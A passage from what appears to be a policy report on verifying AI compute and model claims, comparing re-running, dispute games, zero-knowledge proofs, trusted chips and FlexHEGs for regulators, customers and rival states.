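| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Whether the developer follows its risk plan and publishes the required reports |
| California AB 1405 | None | Nothing new, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register |
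| White House accord | None | Whether the company's safety controls work |

None of the four requires anyone outside the company to check a compute figure. The Commission can at least investigate one, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If staying under the threshold saved that company €30 million, a 5% chance of the full fine would be about enough to deter it. Illinois can impose at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a large developer might take the risk even if it expected to be caught.

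### A company and a regulator disagree about the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. But another model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens, and the company included the best trillion in the training text.

Generating text needs only forward passes, which take about a third of the computation of training on the same number of tokens. Generating all 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company counts only the trillion tokens it kept and reports 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator counts all 10 trillion and gets 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

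The evidence is the model's size, the number of training tokens and the logs of the model that wrote the text, so nobody has to re-run anything. The two sides can bisect the spreadsheet in an afternoon by comparing subtotals, as the bookkeepers did. They will find that they agree about the training and disagree about the synthetic text. The guidelines count discarded samples, which settles that point for the regulator.

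The ruling might not end the argument, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. The company's figure is about 16% below the regulator's, so the company could argue that its estimate was good enough. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall on the wrong side of the threshold and still be within the margin, so a dispute game is more exact than this rule requires. The Commission also needs an exact total less than a treaty inspector would, because it can designate a model as posing systemic risk and can accept or reject a company's arguments against that classification.

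A re-run is more useful if the regulator suspects that the training records are false. On Nvidia H100s running at half their rated speed, as the guidelines assume, the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training would take about 5 million chip-hours, or about $10 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. If the run had a million steps, the regulator's expert could re-run a random stretch of 10,000 of them for about $100,000, using the company's own machines with its engineers present. It isn't clear that the Commission could demand a re-run, because the guidelines describe a power to evaluate models and don't mention repeating their training.

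Sampling is much cheaper here than bisecting the whole run, because the regulator would first have to spend $10 million repeating the run. Bisection might be worth adding if a sampled stretch fails to match and the company contests the result in court. A judge choosing between two expert witnesses would then need only one operation recalculated, for a few dollars at most, instead of paying a third expert another $100,000 to repeat the stretch. Both sides would still have to re-run the stretch with reproducible arithmetic, which the AI Act doesn't require.

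As with rival states, re-running the work a company reports wouldn't expose work it left out, such as generating synthetic text and then deleting the logs. The regulator would do better to check records that others also hold, such as cloud invoices and electricity bills, or to question the engineers. A government can do both far more easily at home than in a rival country.

### A customer doubts which model answered

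Suppose a business customer pays for a company's best model but suspects that a cheaper one answered some of its questions. Unlike a rival state that samples the company's own log, the customer has kept its own copy of the prompts and answers, which the company can't delete. The company also can't know in advance which answers the customer will dispute.

The customer can't repeat the work itself if the company keeps the weights secret. It needs an auditor that both accept, working at the company's site under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would need:

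- the customer's prompts and answers
- the instructions that the company added to each prompt
- the random seed, the batch size and the software version for each answer
- a hash of the model's weights from the date when the company started selling it

Without the hash, the auditor could show only that the answers match whatever weights the company loads on the day of the audit. The company could load the cheaper model and get a perfect match.

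If the cheaper model wrote 5% of the answers, an auditor who picked 59 answers at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it wrote. At half a second of chip time per answer, re-running all 59 takes about 30 seconds. Bisection would save almost nothing, because nearly all the cost is the auditor's time. If the company didn't record the batch sizes, the auditor could use a statistical check such as DiFR instead.

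The check is easier if the model's weights are public and the customer is renting a copy from a hosting company. Anyone with the right chips can then reproduce the answers, and the hosting company has no secret weights to protect.

Deciding whether a company broke its contract may be harder than checking its computation. Companies update their models and change the instructions they add to prompts, often under the same product name. An auditor might find that every answer came from the declared weights even though the customer was right that the product had become worse. Whether that is a breach depends on what the company promised.

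Bisection better suits Verde's intended customer, who pays others to train a model. A $10 million job is worth disputing, and the contract can name an arbitrator before the work begins. Even then, the customer would probably check a sample of the work first to avoid paying for a full second run.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company and can see much of what its staff see. Such an evaluator might be better at finding hidden work than any amount of re-running. Someone who can see the list of jobs on the cluster and talks informally with the engineers has some chance of learning about a run the company never declared. In the threshold dispute, the evaluator might have known about the synthetic text while the model was still writing it.

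Outside evaluators rarely have that kind of access today. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that groups such as METR and Apollo, which test models for developers, often have few resources and see little of how the models are made. An embedded evaluator could also lose independence after months among the people it is checking, or see only the projects the company chooses to show. California's ban on job negotiations and Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers address the more obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't address friendships between evaluators and company staff.

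Re-running makes up for some of this, because its result doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. The evaluator could choose the jobs, keep the hashes and have a sample of the jobs re-run. If the company disputed a finding, another expert could check it without having been there. An evaluator with those powers would seldom need a dispute game.

### Signed answers

Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of what it calls provable inference, which would "sign" a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. This would also be useful to Anthropic, since developers want to know whether an insider has tampered with a model in use, according to the FAR.AI workshop report. The report describes proof of which model version is running as both commercially useful and achievable with current methods.

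If it worked, the doubtful customer would check a signature and wouldn't need an auditor. But a signature shows only who made a statement, and a dishonest company could sign a false one. Something has to tie the signature to the computation, such as a trusted chip, a cryptographic proof, or the knowledge that somebody will re-run a random sample of the signed answers. Because of the signature, the company couldn't later deny which weights it had claimed to use, and a single re-run answer that failed to match would be strong evidence against it.

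Signed answers and outside evaluation also depend on each other. A signature can show that the same weights answered two requests, but not that anybody tested those weights for safety. If an evaluator hashed the weights during testing, others could check whether a signed answer came from the tested weights.

Signatures would not help the regulator in the threshold dispute, because an answer does not show how much compute was used to train the model. The workshop report lists evidence for claims about training compute as a direction for future research.

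## Would cryptographic proofs or trusted chips do the job better?

Country A could supply a cryptographic proof that its result is correct, or do the work on chips that record and sign what they computed, instead of having the work re-run. With either method, country B would no longer need an honest challenger with thousands of chips and access to A's secrets, which is the hardest requirement of a dispute game.

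The methods differ in what B has to trust, what A reveals, what they cost, whether they work on chips already in data centres, and how soon they could be ready.

### A proof in place of the challenger

With a zero-knowledge proof, A's computers produce a short file alongside the result, and B runs a small program that accepts or rejects the file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of such systems, reports that checking takes milliseconds to seconds. If the result is wrong, A has practically no chance of producing a file that B's program accepts. The file reveals nothing about the weights or data except that the claim holds.

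Any country can run the program that checks a cryptographic proof, without repeating the work, so a state without AI chips wouldn't need to take a great power's word for the result. B also couldn't hide A's cheating in exchange for a concession, because every member would see that A had failed to supply a valid proof.

Checking a computation can take much less work than redoing it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a test for matrix multiplication. Suppose A multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and claims that the result has rows (3, 4) and (7, 9). The last number should be 8. B picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives (1, 5), and multiplying the first matrix by (1, 5) gives (11, 23). But multiplying A's claimed result by (1, 2) gives (11, 25), so A made a mistake. For matrices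 with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs about 1/1,400 of the multiplications needed to redo the work.

A proof system turns the whole computation into equations and applies tests of this kind to them. A commits to all the numbers in the computation and then answers random questions about them, in a form that lets B check the answers without seeing the numbers. A gets the questions by hashing its own commitments, so it can't choose them and B doesn't have to take part. Exponentials and similar functions don't reduce to multiplication, so A instead proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

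### What proofs cost today

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic. On AI chips, the two calculations it compares add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the test could reject an honest result. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and use a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips do slowly. A also has to account for every intermediate result, and together these take up far more data than the model. To prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, a chip has to process about 2.9 terabytes, one layer at a time.

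In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that, for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.4 seconds to check.

Later systems are faster or cover more of the work. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into layers, so many computers can prove different layers at once. B can check all the proofs for a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. VeriLoRA proves a fine-tuning step, including the backward pass, but only for a small add-on to weights that stay fixed. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

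The fastest proving speed in the survey by Xia and colleagues comes from Attestable, a company that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one Nvidia H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size. But Attestable published the figure in a blog post without peer review, and the two systems use different chips and settings.

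Proving a whole training run is still far too expensive. The example run of a million steps costs about $43 million, so proving it at 1,000 times that cost would take about $43 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a much higher estimate for training from Baker and colleagues, about 500,000 times the original computation. At that rate, the proof would cost more than $21 trillion.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a narrower claim, so the proving work doesn't grow with the length of training. A commits to a finished model and proves how well it predicts texts that the auditor chooses. Proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens. Such a proof might help B check the model's performance, but it can't show which data or how much compute A used.

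### Proving only the steps that B picks

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to make proofs affordable for large training runs. A would prove only the parts that B picks at random, and hashes would prevent A from changing the rest afterwards. The procedure has five stages:

1. Before training, A publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret description of one training step. The description includes the model's layers, number formats, batch size and random seed.
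2. B picks random examples from the dataset. A trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. A can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which examples B will pick.
3. During training, A's chips hash six blocks of intermediate results in every layer at every step and link the hashes into a chain. Devices on the network hash the traffic between servers, which gives B evidence that A didn't write.
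4. A keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, this takes 81 terabytes.
5. B picks a step, a block of results and some random entries in it. A re-runs that part on its own chips and proves that the entries match the hashes and follow from the declared operation.

Unlike zkLLM, this method would prove the arithmetic that A's chips did, including the rounding. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Freivalds' test doesn't work on rounded numbers, so the proof recalculates entries that B picked, normally 4,605 per block. The chance of missing every wrong entry is about one in 10²⁰ if 1% of the entries are wrong, and about one in 100 if 0.1% are. A single wrong number in a block of 33 million would almost always go undetected, whereas a dispute game would find it. This weakness matters little for most violations, because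 using a different model or different data changes nearly all the numbers.

B would learn the number of layers and the rough size of the model, which is much less than the referee in a dispute game sees.

The design could also enforce a compute cap. A would commit to a maximum before training, and each proof would include a running total of FLOPs that can't exceed it. If A secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use data from outside the committed dataset, and checking seven random steps would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those. If A ran extra steps, the network devices would record more exchanges between servers than A declared. But the devices can't record traffic between chips in the same server, and the scheme wouldn't detect a run in another building.

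The team's estimates of the proving cost assume a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million:

| What A proves | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost of each proof | Suggested number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

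The whole set costs $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget. Even with sampling, proving a full step costs 14 times as much as the step itself, which is about $1,000. The calculation covers only 2,048 tokens, and a real step processes many times more, so a complete proof would probably cost more.

During training, A would incur another 2–10% overhead, mostly from making arithmetic repeatable. Hashing accounts for 0.5–1.5 percentage points of this, assuming better software than the version that added 1.6–3.3%. Nobody has measured the total overhead or the overhead of proving at this scale.

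This estimate doesn't refute the one by Baker and colleagues, because it is for a much weaker check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that proving every entry in a step would take roughly 100,000 times as many equations as proving the sample, so most of the saving comes from proving only the sample.

The team thinks a working version is possible within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029, with coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Nobody has yet done this in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, and the team says a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. A working version also needs an open-design network device that can hash 400 gigabits a second.

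The design covers only dense pre-training, the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. The team expects to extend it to mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning without starting again, but each raises new problems. For example, a mixture-of-experts model chooses which experts to use while it runs, so A would also have to commit to those choices.

Proofs would not show whether a mismatch came from an accidental error or fraud. If one of A's chips silently made an error during training, A's later re-run wouldn't match its own hashes, so A could not produce the proof even if it were honest.

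### Chips that sign a record of their work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on the chip instead of mathematics. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching key for checking signatures. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash. B checks the signature and compares the hash with the hashes of approved software. This process is called attestation.

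Chips could also attest to their results by signing certificates, for instance that a certain model produced a given answer or that a training run used certain code and data. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version already exists as open-source software. Attestation is much faster than a cryptographic proof.

Trusted chips' greatest advantage over both proofs and re-running is that they might show no unreported jobs ran. If a chip could only start with software that logs every job, A couldn't leave any out. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give smaller margins of error than any method of monitoring chips from outside. B would still need a way to recognise models or data that A had disguised.

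A chip could also provide the usage meter that compute accounting lacks. It would count its operations and stop or slow down at a set limit unless it received a new signed licence. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilization, a licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last a chip about 29 days. B could then add up the licences instead of estimating how heavily A had used its chips. A hidden data centre would also become useless once its licences ran out, which no dispute game or proof could achieve.

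Whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that any shutdown could require approval from several parties. They also describe a milder version in which A's own chips issue the licences and B monitors all communication with those chips, so B can see the licences but can't refuse them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would separate the checking from the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a family of designs. In the basic arrangement, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small supervisor processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could enforce a compute cap, limit dataset size or check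 a model's architecture without revealing the details to B.

The rules could be updated as AI changes, and the designs would be open source so that both sides could examine them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers approaches ranging from software changes to custom hardware. Some features might work on existing chips, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full versions would mainly go into new ones. Older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

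### The case against relying on one vendor or country

An attestation is a statement by the company that designed the chip. If that were Nvidia, China would have to trust that an American company had kept no copy of the keys and built in no hidden flaw, and that the US government could not force it to sign something false. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese company. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this dependence on a few companies a liability for any international agreement. Using several chip designers would help only partly, since TSMC manufactures most advanced chips.

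The chips would also sit in A's building, where A's engineers could tamper with them for as long as they liked. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such features as mixed at best. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's trusted hardware in 2024. In 2025, academic teams published attacks that defeated trusted execution environments from several leading chipmakers.

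Fixing a flaw in the chip itself could mean replacing the hardware, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, because the same chip does the checking and the AI work. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

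A separate device avoids some of these problems, because its makers can keep it simple and build it for security alone. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install. They expect an open design such as a FlexHEG to take even longer, because several countries would have to agree on it.

### What Washington and Nvidia did in 2026

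American chip policy in 2026 focused on where chips are and hardly addressed what they compute. The Chip Security Act aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version didn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text would accept periodic inspections as a security mechanism. Smugglers might then be able to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the government would have up to a year after the bill became law to introduce the requirement.

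The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) took this account from MIT Technology Review and noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing.

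By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill, which was not yet law, would direct the US Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor stocks of them.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). On the two newest generations of chips, attestation also confirms that the hardware is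 genuine and its configuration intact. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It did not say when the requirement would take effect.

Fleet Intelligence shows that a manufacturer can collect signed reports from many chips already in use, but those reports don't show what the chips computed. They also go to an American company, to help its customers pass US government audits. China would probably regard a treaty built on the same system as an extension of American export controls, which makes these chips harder to use as a neutral source of evidence.

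### Combining the methods

A proof would take far less computation if A had to prove only the disputed operation. Suppose A and a challenger have narrowed their dispute to one number in the result of a matrix multiplication. That number is the sum of 4,096 products. A's proof would need about 370,000 equations for the arithmetic and another 12 million to tie the weights and inputs to their hashes. At the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one chip could produce the proof in about 13 seconds. The referee would see none of A's weights, and any other state could check the ruling.

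This combination hides A's secrets only from the referee. The challenger still needs the code, weights and data to re-run the work, so the combination still requires a sealed evaluation environment and an honest challenger.

When checking inference, B could avoid both by asking A to prove a random sample of its answers instead of re-running them. At zkLLM's speed of 803 seconds per proof, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs in a day. B's computers would never enter A's building. But zkLLM's figure is for a whole-number version of a model with 13 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models. A would have to serve customers with a whole-number version of its own model, or B would have to accept that the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

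*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that gives up some secrecy for speed. A commits to every intermediate result in computing an answer, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, and then reveals only a few random paths through the network. B can check them in about 12 milliseconds. Each check reveals about 3.4 megabytes, including some of the model's weights, so B could collect a large part of the model over thousands of checks. A company might accept that risk with an auditor under contract, but A is unlikely to accept it with a rival.

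Trusted chips and random re-runs would best cover each other's weaknesses. The chips would sign a complete log of their jobs, and B would re-run a sample of the log. A would have to break the chips to hide a forbidden job, and would also need a record that passes a re-run to describe the job falsely. If a re-run didn't match the signed record, B would have a reason to examine the chip. Both checks would fail if B re-ran the work on chips with the same hidden flaw as A's.

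Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan a similar combination. Early users would rely on network cards that sign their own reports, because data centres can install these now. Auditor-owned devices would later replace the cards, since a state could more easily sabotage the cards or their software.

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust, so they would suit rival states best if they were as fast as re-running the computation. For now, re-running random samples is probably the quickest of these methods to deploy, but only trusted chips offer a direct way to show that a data centre ran nothing else.

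| Test | Re-running and dispute games | Zero-knowledge proofs | Attestation by AI chips | FlexHEGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What B must trust | At least one honest challenger | The mathematics, the checking program and, in the June 2026 design, the network devices | The chip's maker, and security features in A's hands | An open design, its manufacture and a tamper-proof box |
| What A reveals | Everything to the challenger, or a verdict if the re-run takes place in a sealed room | The proven claim and, in the June 2026 design, the model's rough size | The signed statement | Only what the rule requires |
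| Cost | A second full run, or a small part of one for a sample, plus slower arithmetic | About 1,000 times the work for one fine-tuning step, or an estimated 2–10% of training plus 0.33% for sampled proofs | Little extra computing, but flawed chips may need replacing | New hardware for each chip or server |
| Works on installed chips | Yes, if A can make its results repeatable | Yes, with network devices added | Only on chips with the right security features | Partly, and full versions need new chips |
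| When it could be ready | Inference checks within weeks or months by Cankaya's target, training later | Small models now, dense pre-training by mid-2029 if the estimate holds | On sale now, but probably not secure against a state | Probably more than six to ten years |
| Could show that nothing else ran | No | No | Possibly, if every chip has to log every job | Possibly, and unlicensed chips could stop working |
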